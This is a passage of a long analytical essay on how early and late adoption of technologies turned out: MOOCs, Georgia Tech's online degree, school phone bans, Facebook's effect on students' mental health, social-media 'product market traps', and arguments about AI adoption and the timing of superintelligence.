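Thrun argued that critics had judged the project too early and that new ideas need several attempts. The summer results seem to support him, but both the teaching and the students had changed. Instructors had, for instance, explained more clearly what they expected. Udacity had opened the summer courses to anyone, and 53% of those who enrolled already had a degree, according to e-Literate's *SJSU Plus Udacity Update*. The university had also made it easier to withdraw, and the share of students who stayed to the end fell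 from 83% to about 60%. If statistics lost students at that rate and its pass rate excludes those who withdrew, as it did in spring, then only about half of those who enrolled in the summer course passed, compared with about 45% in spring.

Laraway, Bathurst and colleagues at the university later found that the first Udacity courses did worse than classroom teaching. They also found that online courses the university had redesigned did about as well as the classroom, so teaching online was not the main problem.

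Many observers blamed the haste on political pressure, particularly from Governor Jerry Brown, who hoped online courses would save money. The haste also made it harder to learn from the pilot. Firmin and colleagues started their research after the courses had begun, waited months for usable data from Udacity, and published in September, after the summer session had ended. Still, the spring pilot involved only 274 students, which made it a far smaller mistake than South Korea's AI textbooks.

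### Six years of courses from Harvard and MIT

Harvard and MIT gave researchers the records of their edX courses, so outsiders know more about these courses than about most MOOCs. Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente analysed 565 runs of 261 courses, from their start in 2012 to May 2018. The courses had 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million people, who spent 48 million hours on them, or about eight and a half hours each.

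In 52% of registrations, the learner never opened the course materials. Few learners came back for another course the next year, and the share fell with each new group:

| Year of first course | New learners | Took a course the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 192,255 | 37.5% |
| 2013–14 | 755,800 | 27.2% |
| 2014–15 | 630,992 | 23.1% |
| 2015–16 | 1,108,858 | 11.7% |
| 2016–17 | 531,213 | 10.0% |

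In the first year, learners earned about five certificates for every 100 registrations, and in the second about three. Low completion is not necessarily a failure, since someone who registers out of curiosity and watches two good lectures has lost nothing. But Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente found that completion didn't improve over the six years, either among learners who had said they intended to finish or among those who had paid for a certificate.

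The courses also did not mainly reach people without access to a university. In 2012–13, 59% of registrations came from the countries that the United Nations ranks highest for human development, and this rose to 66% a year later. The share from the lowest-ranked countries fell from 3.6% to 1.8%, although the number of registrations from those countries tripled. Nearly all the later growth also came from the richest countries.

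Low completion seemed easy to fix at first, because in smaller experiments, prompts that asked learners to plan when they would study had raised completion by as much as 29%. *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result* (Young, 2020) describes how Reich and several colleagues set out to confirm this in a trial that they expected to take six to nine months but that took two and a half years. Harvard Gazette's *Another disappointment for MOOCs* reports that the trial covered 269,169 students in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. After a survey at the start of each course, a computer randomly gave students one of several short exercises or none. Some exercises had students plan ahead or choose someone to hold them to account, and another asked them to write about how finishing the course reflected their values.

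None of the five exercises raised completion overall. The planning exercises made students more active for the first week or two, and then the effect faded. The exercise about values raised completion by almost 3% among students from less developed countries, but only in courses where they had lagged behind other students. In some other courses it lowered their completion. In the second year the researchers used the first year's data to choose an exercise for each student, but this worked no better than choosing at random or offering nothing.

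The early experiments could have misled a university that had waited for evidence, because their results were good and one had 60,000 participants. Waiting helps only if somebody repeats a promising result in other settings before everyone acts on it.

### Georgia Tech's online master's degree

The most successful programme to come out of the MOOC movement charged tuition and restricted admission. In May 2013 the Georgia Institute of Technology, a leading public university, announced an online master's degree in computer science on Udacity's platform. It cost about $7,000, less than a sixth of what students from other states paid for the same degree on campus. The university gave online and campus students the same courses and marked them by the same standards. Each teaching assistant looked after about 50 students, which free courses could not afford.

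Goodman and colleagues found that the average applicant to the campus degree was a 24-year-old from abroad who had recently finished college, while the average online applicant was a 34-year-old American with a job. Few people applied to both, which suggests that the online degree wasn't taking students from the campus.

Goodman and colleagues used the first admissions round to test whether the online students would otherwise have studied elsewhere. The admissions officer read applications in order of college grades and stopped after finding about 500 people to admit immediately. That point came at a grade average of 3.26 out of 4, which applicants couldn't have known in advance, so people just above and just below it were nearly identical. Those just above it were about 20 percentage points more likely to be admitted and about 20 points more likely to enrol. Those just below it were no more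 likely to enrol anywhere else, so for these applicants, at least, the alternative to this degree was no degree.

Of the students who started in 2014, 62% were still enrolled two years later. When the university marked final exams without knowing who had studied online, online students did slightly better than campus students, though they may have known more to begin with. Goodman and colleagues estimate that the programme produces at least 725 additional American graduates a year and raises the national number of computer science master's degrees by about 7%. They have no data on whether the graduates earned more.

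If Georgia Tech had waited a year to launch its online master's in computer science, several hundred people would have got their degrees a year later, or perhaps not at all. The programme grew quickly after its early start, from 380 students in its first semester to 6,365 in spring 2018, according to Georgia Tech's *Not Your Grandfather's Graduate Degree*. Georgia Tech's *2024 OMSCS Annual Report* counts more than 10,000 graduates in the programme's first ten years. Georgia Tech (2026) announced a similar degree in artificial intelligence in October 2026.

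But the programme didn't do what Koller had hoped free courses would do. Its students were college graduates, and Georgia Tech had designed it for a group it knew how to teach.

### What became of the companies

Free courses didn't cover their costs, so the providers began to charge. By 2018 Coursera, Udacity and edX had all put some of their free material behind paywalls and were helping universities to sell online master's degrees. The MOOC providers had set out to transform higher education, but they were now competing with companies such as 2U, which had for years run online degrees for universities in return for a share of the tuition fees.

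In 2021, during the pandemic boom in online learning, 2U bought edX for $800 million. The money went to a non-profit organisation led by Harvard and MIT, so their early investment turned out well financially. 2U had entered the MOOC market nine years after edX's founders, and paid a high price even though the weak completion figures had been public for years. It filed for bankruptcy protection in July 2024 and emerged later that year as a private company with much less debt. Accenture, a consulting firm, bought Udacity in 2024. Coursera went public in 2021 and agreed in December 2025 to merge with Udemy, another seller of online courses.

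### Early joiners, late joiners and universities that stayed out

Harvard and MIT spent the most and gained the most, including research that other universities could read for free. Virginia paid no fee, but its professors had to make the courses. Duke Today's *Coursera in the Classroom* (2013) describes a professor at Duke, another Coursera partner, who reused his recorded lectures and other online material in his campus classes, though his workload didn't fall. In *Disruption Disrupted* (2019), Feldstein recounts hearing from a campus official that the university's MOOCs served much the same purpose as its marketing videos on YouTube, which cost far less and had more viewers.

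Joining later helped only universities that learned from the pioneers. Arizona State University started its Global Freshman Academy, which offered first-year college courses through edX, in 2015, when low completion rates for online courses of this kind were already well known. By 2019, when the university had largely closed the academy, 373,000 people had enrolled, but only 8,090 had completed a course with a C or better, and fewer than 150 had gone on to study for a degree at the university.

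The University of Illinois started an online business degree in 2016, partly inspired by Georgia Tech's programme. The degree cost about $22,000, a third of the usual price. By then Georgia Tech had shown that working adults wanted such degrees, and had recovered its computer science department's investment within three years of starting. Georgia Tech's first courses cost about $300,000 each to produce, and later ones less than $200,000. Over 30 courses, that difference would save about $3 million. Some of the saving probably came from Georgia Tech's own experience making courses, so a newcomer might not get all of it.

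Universities that stayed out saved the cost of making courses and seem to have lost little. From 2019 they could license other universities' courses from Coursera. They gave up some publicity and the chance to experiment, but a university could also experiment with its own students, as San José State did with its redesigned courses.

The early joiners might have had an advantage when the pandemic closed campuses in March 2020, but it was probably small. A MOOC takes a few professors and a film crew months to make, whereas in 2020 every lecturer had to move classes online within days and keep in touch with existing students. Dustin Tingley, one of the researchers on the trial of prompts, called MOOCs "a different learning context". Coursera also gave universities affected by the closures free access to its catalogue, including those that had never made a course for it.

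Experience of teaching enrolled students online was probably more useful in 2020 than experience with MOOCs. Georgia Tech had 12,339 students in online master's programmes in the autumn of 2019 (Georgia Tech, 2019), so many of its staff already knew how to run courses and exams at a distance. Virginia had similar experience on a smaller scale, from programmes older than Coursera. A fair test of early adoption would have to compare universities of similar wealth, because most of the first to join the MOOC platforms were rich and would probably have coped better in 2020 anyway, as rich school systems did.

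## Phones and social media in schools

A university could stay off Coursera without losing its students, or join and leave the next year. Teenagers have less freedom with social media. If most of a class arranges its parties on Instagram, a pupil who waits to join doesn't keep the social life she had before, because the invitations are now sent there. The network effect that can protect an early seller also makes it hard for users to leave, since each would have to leave alone. The result is lock-in, where leaving a technology is so hard that people stick with a poor choice.

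The harms of social media are also hard to find early. A drug trial with a few hundred volunteers reveals the common side effects because one patient's pill does not affect the next patient. A trial that gave one student in a college a Facebook account would have revealed almost nothing, because she would have had no classmates there to compare herself with. If a harm comes from watching everybody else's social life, it appears only once most people have joined, and by then leaving is difficult.

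### How schools let phones in and took them away again

Pupils brought their own phones to school. According to *Ill Communication* (Beland and Murphy, 2014), 72% of American teenagers and about 90% of English teenagers owned a mobile phone in 2012. Some people wanted schools to ban phones completely, and others wanted teachers to use them in lessons.

In the early 2010s many American districts adopted "bring your own device" rules, which let pupils use their own phones and laptops in class. This appealed to districts that could not afford a computer for every child. Some teachers posted homework in Facebook groups and held class discussions on Twitter. New York City, the largest school district in the country, lifted its phone ban in March 2015. Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted parents to be able to reach their children. The ban had also been unfair in practice, because pupils at schools with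 metal detectors, many of them in poor neighbourhoods, often paid about a dollar a day to leave their phones in a van outside, while pupils elsewhere kept theirs in their bags.

Swedish schools were already banning phones. Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors (2019), in *The Impact of Banning Mobile Phones in Swedish Secondary Schools*, asked 1,086 schools whether and when they had introduced a ban. The number with a ban rose from 73 to 119 in one year around 2014 and reached 631, or 58%, by 2017. In 2018, France banned secondary pupils from using phones during the school day.

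Florida passed the first statewide ban in the United States in 2023. It covered only lessons, but a 2025 law extended it to the whole day in elementary and middle schools. New York State introduced an all-day ban in September 2025, ten years after New York City's mayor had allowed phones in the city's schools. By November 2026 at least 40 states and the District of Columbia had banned or restricted phones (Barshay, 2026, *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*). Almost two dozen states have passed laws that cover the whole school day (Figlio and Özek, 2026). Worldwide, a quarter of countries had a school phone ban in 2023, and more than half now have some legal limit.

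Schools that had built phones into their teaching found them harder to remove. Sweden has banned phones in classrooms since August 2022, except for educational purposes. Anita Grigic Magnusson studied four schools for a doctoral thesis and found that pupils needed their phones for schoolwork and got them into the classroom despite the ban, according to the Swedish Research Council.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

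The best evidence on how social media affects a whole community comes from Facebook's first years. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when anyone could join. When a college gained access, its students usually signed up quickly and in large numbers.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that hadn't. The first colleges to get Facebook were unusually selective, but this doesn't bias the comparison as long as mental health there would otherwise have followed the same trend as elsewhere.

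Facebook's arrival at a college raised an index of poor mental health among students by 0.085 standard deviations. That is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and equivalent to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect grew the longer students had access, at least over the two and a half years that the data cover. More students also reported that poor mental health had hurt their academic work.

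Braghieri and colleagues think the cause was students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. The effect was larger among students who might feel left out, such as those who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' use of other drugs, which fits what people posted at the time.

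The study lists several limits. Students reported their own symptoms, the sample included no schoolchildren, and Facebook in 2005 had no news feed or endless stream of videos. Today's platforms could be more harmful, or users may have learned to protect themselves.

### The dispute over the size of the harm

Between 2009 and 2019 the share of American adolescents with depression rose from 8.1% to 15.9%. Jonathan Haidt, a professor at New York University, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are largely responsible because they reduce children's sleep, time with friends and ability to concentrate. He wants no social media before 16 and no phones in school.

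Sceptics reply that two things can rise together without being connected. The psychologist Candice Odgers argues that young people who are already unhappy may use social media more, which would produce the same correlation. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being.

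That figure sounds smaller than it is, because if use accounts for 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a pupil whose use is one SD above average has well-being about 0.06 SD below average. Braghieri and colleagues' 0.085 SD is not much bigger, so the two sides disagree less about the size of the effect than about whether it matters when it reaches nearly every teenager.

Surveys that compare heavy and light users also miss any harm that both groups share. If a class's move to Instagram makes everyone in it lonelier, including those who never joined, the comparison will show no difference. The Facebook study avoids this problem by comparing whole colleges. Under what Braghieri and colleagues call relatively strong assumptions, Facebook accounts for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. The study therefore does not support the claim that social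 media explains most of the rise in mental illness.

### What phone bans did for learning

Schools can limit phones without settling that dispute, because phones may distract pupils even if they don't make them unhappy. The first large study, *Ill Communication* (Beland and Murphy, 2016, journal version), surveyed schools in four English cities and found that exam results rose by 0.07 standard deviations after a school banned phones. The lowest achievers gained about 0.14, and high achievers gained nothing significant, according to Teacher magazine's *Mobile phones in the classroom*. The study covered 91 schools from 2001 to 2013, so much of it predates the smartphone.

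Sweden's prime minister cited this result when he proposed a national ban. Kessel and colleagues then repeated the analysis with Swedish data and found no effect on final grades or on the national maths test. Their estimates were precise enough to exclude even small gains. Of the schools they approached, 76% answered their survey, against 21% in England, but they got this response by keeping the survey short and did not ask how strictly schools enforced their bans. They suggest that many Swedish teachers already kept phones out of lessons, whatever the school's policy. Also, 70% of Swedish pupils in eighth grade had their own computers, which can distract them just as much.

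Three American studies have followed since October 2025. *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) covers a Florida school district, one of the country's ten largest, where pupils had to keep their phones silent and in their bags all day. The ban applied to every school, so Figlio and Özek compared schools where pupils had used phones a lot with schools where they had used them little. They measured phone use by counting phone signals on ordinary school days and subtracting the count for days when only staff came in.

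The other two studies cover the whole country and look at pouches that lock with a magnet. Pupils seal their phones inside on arrival and carry the pouch until they go home. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) and *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026) compared schools that adopted the pouches with schools that did not. The first had only average scores for each school, while the second followed 3.3 million individual pupils from autumn to spring.

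| | Figlio and Özek | Allcott and colleagues | Burland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone signals during school hours | – | About 30% fewer by the third year | About 20% fewer |
| Test scores | 0.6 percentiles higher, or about 0.016 SD | No change on average; the data rule out gains above 0.008 SD | About 0.01 SD higher growth each year |
| Suspensions in the first year | 12% higher | 16% higher | – |
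| Suspensions later | Mostly back to normal | Back to normal | – |
| Pupils' well-being | – | 0.2 SD lower in the first year, later 0.16 SD higher | – |

The signals understate how well pouches work, because they include teachers' phones and phones left on but idle. Teachers told Allcott and colleagues that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%. Test scores barely changed even though pupils used their phones much less. Allcott and colleagues suggest that some pupils may have chatted or watched laptop videos instead.

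In Allcott and colleagues' data, test scores rose by 0.024 SD in high schools, mostly in maths, and fell by about half as much in middle schools. In Florida, pupils had fewer unexcused absences, which may explain nearly half of the gain in the state's middle and high schools. Unlike Beland and Murphy, Burland and colleagues found no larger benefit for weaker pupils, though fewer pupils at every level had a very bad year in reading.

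The first year of a ban looks like the dip in performance that factories have when they install new machines. Teachers had to enforce an unpopular rule, and the change hurt some pupils more than others. In Florida, in-school suspensions of Black pupils rose by about 30%. A district that judged its ban after one year would have seen more punishment and little improvement in learning, and might have dropped the ban before the benefits came.

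Barshay puts the gain found by Burland and colleagues at 0.0087 SD and calls it "teeny-tiny". Thomas Kane, who co-wrote the study, told her that pouches are better value than tutoring because they cost only about $25 per pupil. He is right about intensive tutoring, which costs $3,000 a pupil for a gain of 0.3 SD, or $100 for each 0.01 SD, compared with $29 for pouches. But the maths software tested in Tennessee cost about $2 for each 0.01 SD, not counting the staff who ran the sessions.

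Burland and colleagues also argue that small gains add up. A pupil who gained 0.0087 SD in each of 12 school years would finish about 0.1 SD ahead. That gain would be worth having, but nobody has observed it yet, and it fits poorly with Allcott and colleagues' results. If gains accumulated at that rate, schools in their third year of pouches should have been nearly 0.03 SD ahead, and an average of zero over the first three years would be surprising.

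Conversions of such figures into teaching time are unreliable. Burland and colleagues equate their 0.01 SD with one to two weeks of extra instruction. The University of Texas at Austin's *Mobile Phone Bans Lead to Rise in Student Test Scores* equates the English gain, seven times as large, with five extra school days. These conversions can't both be right. At the second rate, an ordinary school year would raise scores by about 2.5 SD, far more than pupils learn, so the English gain represents much more than a week of teaching.

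Evidence from elsewhere is similarly mixed. Allcott and colleagues cite studies finding that bans raised test scores in Spain and Rio de Janeiro, and that they raised girls' grades and reduced bullying in Norway. In Chile, classroom restrictions had no measurable effect on test scores. Together, these results suggest that a school that kept its ban throughout the 2010s did not lower its pupils' test scores by doing so, and may have helped them slightly. It also avoided the rise in suspensions that other schools had when they took phones away.

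### Why people stay on platforms they would rather see gone

A school can lock phones away for seven hours, but pupils get them back when they leave. Whether they can then choose to stay off social media depends on how much they lose by being the only one without it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) measured this loss in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students.

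The researchers first asked how much money a student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everybody else carried on. Students had reason to answer honestly, because one who exaggerated might miss a payment worth taking. The researchers then asked for the price if the other participating students at the same university were leaving too. Finally, they asked students to value a deactivation of everyone's accounts, including their own. Students knew that the researchers would carry this out if they could recruit two thirds of the university.

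| Average for active users, over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they needed to leave if the others left too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

These answers are consistent because they compare using TikTok with different alternatives. Bursztyn and colleagues set the value of a world without TikTok at zero. On that scale, using it for four weeks is worth −$24 to a student. She would have to be paid $55 to quit while others kept using it, so being the one without it is worth $55 less, or −$79. She keeps using TikTok because quitting alone would be worse, although she would prefer that nobody had it.

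Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a product market trap, though an economist who looked only at the first row would conclude that TikTok makes its users better off. When they asked users in the trap why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out. As a check, they ran the same experiment with map apps, which do little harm to people who don't have them, and found that students did not want those apps gone.

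TikTok also affected students who stayed off it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that users would pay an average of $24 for a campus without TikTok, and that the average rose to $43 when non-users were included. The non-users must therefore have wanted it gone even more than the users did. Waiting protects a hospital from a bad scanner, but staying off TikTok did not protect these students from the effects of their friends using it.

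The exact amounts are uncertain. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually tired of social media. They thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had about a 45% chance of happening. Students who thought it more likely were more in favor of it, so doubts about whether it would happen probably made the trap look smaller than it is. The result for Instagram is also much weaker than the result for TikTok, since fewer than half of Instagram's users would pay to be rid of it.

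Other products may work the same way. In *Non-User Externalities* (Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering 25 product markets found that pressure on people who don't own a product is common, though it arises differently across products.

### Waiting alone and waiting together

The disadvantage of adopting late depends on how many others do the same. A child whose parents refuse her a smartphone until 14 is left out of much less if her closest friends wait too. Some American parents coordinate through a pledge called Wait Until 8th, which asks families to delay smartphones until at least the end of eighth grade. It takes effect only when ten families in the same school year have signed, so no family has to go first.

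Schools are a convenient place to restrict phones because most of a pupil's friends are at the same school and staff can see who breaks the rule. Pupils generally dislike phone pouches and parents generally support them, but because the restriction applies to everyone, no pupil misses messages at lunch that all the others have read.

Agreement alone may not keep a larger group off a platform, though. In the experiment, TikTok users still wanted $39 to stay off when the other participants were leaving. A hundred users who left together would gain $2,400 in total, but each could gain more by going back. They were tempted back partly because students outside the experiment would have stayed on TikTok, so a complete exit might be more stable. But a group that leaves will usually need some way to enforce the agreement.

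Australia shows how difficult it is for a whole country to delay children's use of social media. Since 10 December 2025 it has required platforms to keep out children under 16. Three months later, account ownership among children had fallen from 52% to 42%, but more than eight in ten still used social media, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). The country's internet regulator blamed companies' weak age checks. Most children aged 10 to 15 used social media as often as before, and their parents knew less about it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026). Only 7% told the regulator that they had got round the limit with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Most didn't need one because simpler tricks, such as drawing on a moustache, worked.

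An Australian child who obeyed the law in March 2026 was thus still one of very few. These results come from the law's first months, and better age checks may change them. Children who turn 10 now may also find it easier to stay off social media than those who had to give up an account, because their friends will not have joined either.

Most governments considering age limits for social media have not yet put one into effect. Perrino (2026), in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, counts more than 60 countries that are formally exploring limits and seven that had put one into effect by mid-October 2026. Malaysia postponed its limit from June 2026 to January 2027 after companies refused to check identity documents. Britain announced in June 2026 that it would bar under-16s, while Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or oppose a full ban. The European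 Commission has proposed excluding children under 13 and restricting what platforms may offer those under 15. Many governments prefer to regulate how platforms are designed, which doesn't force any users off them.

Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can raise demand for its product by making life worse for people who don't have it, and that platforms have features that do this. This gives some support to a rule against such features. The rule would make it easier to stay away, so a family could wait even if the rest of the class didn't.

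### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can change a technology most easily when it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Campaigners who want early limits on AI often cite social media as an example.

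Social media fits the description fairly well. In 2004 a college could have refused Facebook and lost almost nothing, but nobody had evidence against it. Two decades later there is evidence, and a national law backed by fines has reduced account ownership by ten percentage points.

Phones in schools are a poor example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology becomes hard to control by the time its harms are clear. Schools reversed their policy within a few years, and teachers saw most of the misuse disappear. Schools that bought pouches spent about $25 per pupil. Removing phones was easy because schools already controlled the building and the timetable, and because most lessons still worked without them. It would have been harder if more pupils had needed phones for schoolwork, as some in Sweden did. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they could correct later,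 and a school follows that advice if it allows phones but sets no work that requires them.

His account also suggests that people learn more about a technology with time, but this hardly happened with social media. Once nearly every teenager used it, researchers had few places without it left for comparison. The best opportunity came between 2004 and 2006, when some colleges had Facebook and others were still waiting for it. The students' answers to the health survey were on file within a few years, but the study that used them to measure Facebook's effect appeared in 2022. An analysis in 2008 would have come while most schoolchildren still had no smartphone, and before schools decided whether to allow Facebook in lessons.

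## How debates on AI deployment argue from this history

Schools had to decide about phones years before anyone measured Facebook's effects on students. People deciding about AI have more history to draw on, and both enthusiasts and sceptics cite it, usually one case at a time. Eight arguments recur. Each depends on a premise its users rarely state, and the earlier cases make it possible to check most of these premises.

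### Waiting means falling behind

In 2018 researchers at the McKinsey Global Institute, part of the consulting firm McKinsey, warned in MIT Sloan Management Review that a wait-and-see strategy "could be a costly mistake". They had collected more than 400 examples of AI use in 19 industries and simulated how AI would spread among companies. In the simulation, companies that used a full suite of AI technologies within five years doubled their normal profits by 2030, and about $1 trillion of profit shifted to them from competitors. In the institute's discussion paper *Notes from the AI frontier*, published the same year, companies without such a suite by 2030 lost about 20% of their cash flow.

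The simulation could not show whether early adoption pays, because the researchers had entered the profit growth from adoption as an input. Its adoption forecast, however, can be checked against McKinsey's later surveys. The share of respondents whose organisations used AI in at least one business area rose from 20% in 2017 to 58% in 2019, then slipped to 50% in 2022. Michael Chui, who had worked on the simulation, said in a McKinsey article that year that "we have reached a plateau". ChatGPT appeared soon afterwards, and by August 2026 nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*). The simulation had put the figure at about 70% by 2030, so AI has spread faster than forecast, at least among organisations that answer McKinsey's surveys.

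Profits have been slower to appear. Only 37% of respondents in 2026 credited AI with any of their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6% were "high performers", which credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and call its effect significant. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* (2022) put high performers at about 8%, when the threshold was 20% of profit. The surveys may not be strictly comparable, but the share of high performers has not grown even though the profit threshold is much lower.

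McKinsey found signs in 2022 that the leaders were pulling ahead. They were nearly eight times as likely as others to spend at least a fifth of their digital budget on AI, and they had less trouble hiring specialists. But McKinsey chose these companies for their success, so the comparison leaves out any that spent as much and failed. The forecast runs to 2030 and could still come true. But a company that acted on it in 2018 would have had to adopt its full suite of AI tools by 2023, and most of those tools would have predated ChatGPT. Companies that adopted AI in those years grew more slowly than similar ones that didn't.

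In *The Second Mover Advantage*, BCG consultants Levin, Tretiakov and Wagner (2026) accept that companies which adopted AI before 2025 paid too much for immature technology. They describe the reward from AI as the share of its potential value that a company achieves, multiplied by how far this sets the company apart from its rivals, minus the cost of entry. Running a leading language model cost about $30 per million tokens (pieces of words) in 2021, less than $2 by 2024 and at most 25 cents now. A project that once took 18 months now takes three to six. Because few companies use AI well yet, they conclude that 2025 and 2026 are the best years to invest, and that companies starting in 2027 or later will face "a structural loss of competitiveness that is hard to reverse".

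The advice to let others make the early mistakes fits what happened to French mill owners. The 2027 deadline has much less evidence behind it. Levin and colleagues label their curves "directionally illustrative", so the date is a judgment rather than a measurement. They also write that the last companies to move will get "the same capabilities as their competitors at roughly the same cost", which means they catch up. Those companies would stay behind only if customers who left in the meantime never came back. Levin and colleagues do forecast lost customers in car sales, and they expect a much wider gap between fast and slow manufacturers in China, where buyers switch brands easily, than in Europe.

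Their main statistic is that companies which have integrated AI are more than four times as likely to report a significant effect on profit as companies still running pilots. This doesn't show that the pilots should have been expanded, because companies tend to expand the pilots that work. BCG also sells help with adopting AI. An early start guarantees little even by BCG's own figures, in which 60% of companies see minimal returns despite heavy investment. Levin and colleagues think the best moment differs by department. They think it is now for software development, but 18 to 36 months away for finance, personnel and purchasing.

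### Adoption is inevitable

In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026), a consultant tells managers that "doing nothing is not neutrality, because the tools arrive anyway". He is right that the tools arrive, since an organisation that ignores AI will still have staff who use it, just as schools that bought no AI tools still had pupils who used ChatGPT.

The argument goes wrong when it assumes that an organisation must build itself around a tool because the tool has arrived. Phones spread in schools without any decision to adopt them, and the schools later locked them in pouches. South Korea's government put AI textbooks into schools, but most pupils never logged in. The University of Virginia's board expected a "tsunami" of online learning, but the university lost nothing visible by moving gradually.

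Even if adoption were inevitable, that would be a weak reason to hurry, because a late adopter would still get the technology, probably at a lower price. Neely more modestly advises leaders to find out which of their approval rules exist for good reason and which are "habit wearing a compliance badge", and to change the second kind before a supplier's timetable forces them to. He also concedes that organisations that redesign their rules quickly often lose controls they later miss.

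### One learns only by using

Levin and colleagues predict that companies which let AI agents write and test their software will build an advantage "that latecomers cannot replicate". For that to happen, what early users learn must stay useful and private. BCG's own figures suggest otherwise, because companies that started late reached working systems in a third of the time or less. If the second wave could learn so easily from the pioneers, later companies probably can too.

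Most of the earlier cases suggest that adopting a technology early gives little lasting advantage. Younger French cotton mills outperformed older ones, Peruvian pupils' skill with a special laptop did not help them use the internet, and pupils in Tennessee who started with the AI tutor a year late did not end up behind. But a factory can learn only from its own experience which of its routines a new system will disrupt, which is a reason to try AI on a small scale.

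Using a tool can also get in the way of learning. Justin Reich told the Ryan Institute on Complexity that he had recently asked every engineer he could find at Google DeepMind whether they knew how to train a junior engineer to write code with an AI assistant. All of them said no. Senior engineers can check the assistant's code because they learned to program without one. A junior engineer may accept code with a hidden fault and never learn to find it. The Turkish pupils who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot had the same problem, and they did well in practice but worse in the exam.

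Reich infers that a school can't be expected to teach what Google hasn't worked out. He notes that American schools have taught "social media literacy" for 10 to 15 years without much visible effect on teenagers' habits.

### Delay costs lives

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too, since disease and old age already kill 170,000 people a day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. The operation may kill him at once, but without it he has little time left.

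Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without it, the average person alive today has 40 years left. If the launch goes well, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means whenever x is below about 97%.

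The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%. The promised benefit is therefore the part of the argument that most needs evidence. Doctors who argued for streptokinase in the 1980s could cite 33 trials, but nobody has tested a cure for ageing designed by superintelligence.

Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In most of his scenarios the best delay is a few years at most. It is short when safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon falls, and also when safety hardly improves, because waiting gains little. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the first such system is built, because researchers can then study it directly. The best plan is therefore often to build the system quickly and pause for months or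 a few years before full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

His model probably overstates the harm of a short pause. In the model, people have 40 years left to live on average, and 2.5% of them die each year. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is about 0.75% of the world's population, because most people alive are still young. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, a year's delay is worthwhile at the model's death rate if it lowers the risk to below about 18%. At the real death rate, lowering it to below about 19.4% is enough.

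In a further version, nobody knows at the start how dangerous the system is. Seven levels of risk between 1% and 99% are equally likely, and researchers run a new test each time their work cuts the danger by another fifth. The best policy is to launch soon if the tests go well and keep waiting if they go badly. The hospital's decision about a scanner follows the same reasoning, which is much easier to defend than a fixed date. But the policy requires a developer that is able to wait, and since rivals are only months behind, a company that paused alone for a year would probably lose its lead.

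The largest objection is that Bostrom considers only people alive today. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, is struck by this "single-minded focus" because Bostrom's earlier work helped to found the view that the far future matters enormously. Bostrom acknowledges that a paper he wrote in 2003 showed that even very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delays reduce the risk of human extinction. Readers have also pointed out that the simple formula would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years, which almost nobody would accept.

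Bostrom does not claim that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* settles policy. When he posted the paper on an online forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers, and the paper lists many ways a pause could go wrong. People who quote only the figure of 170,000 deaths leave this out.

### Past hype failed, so this will

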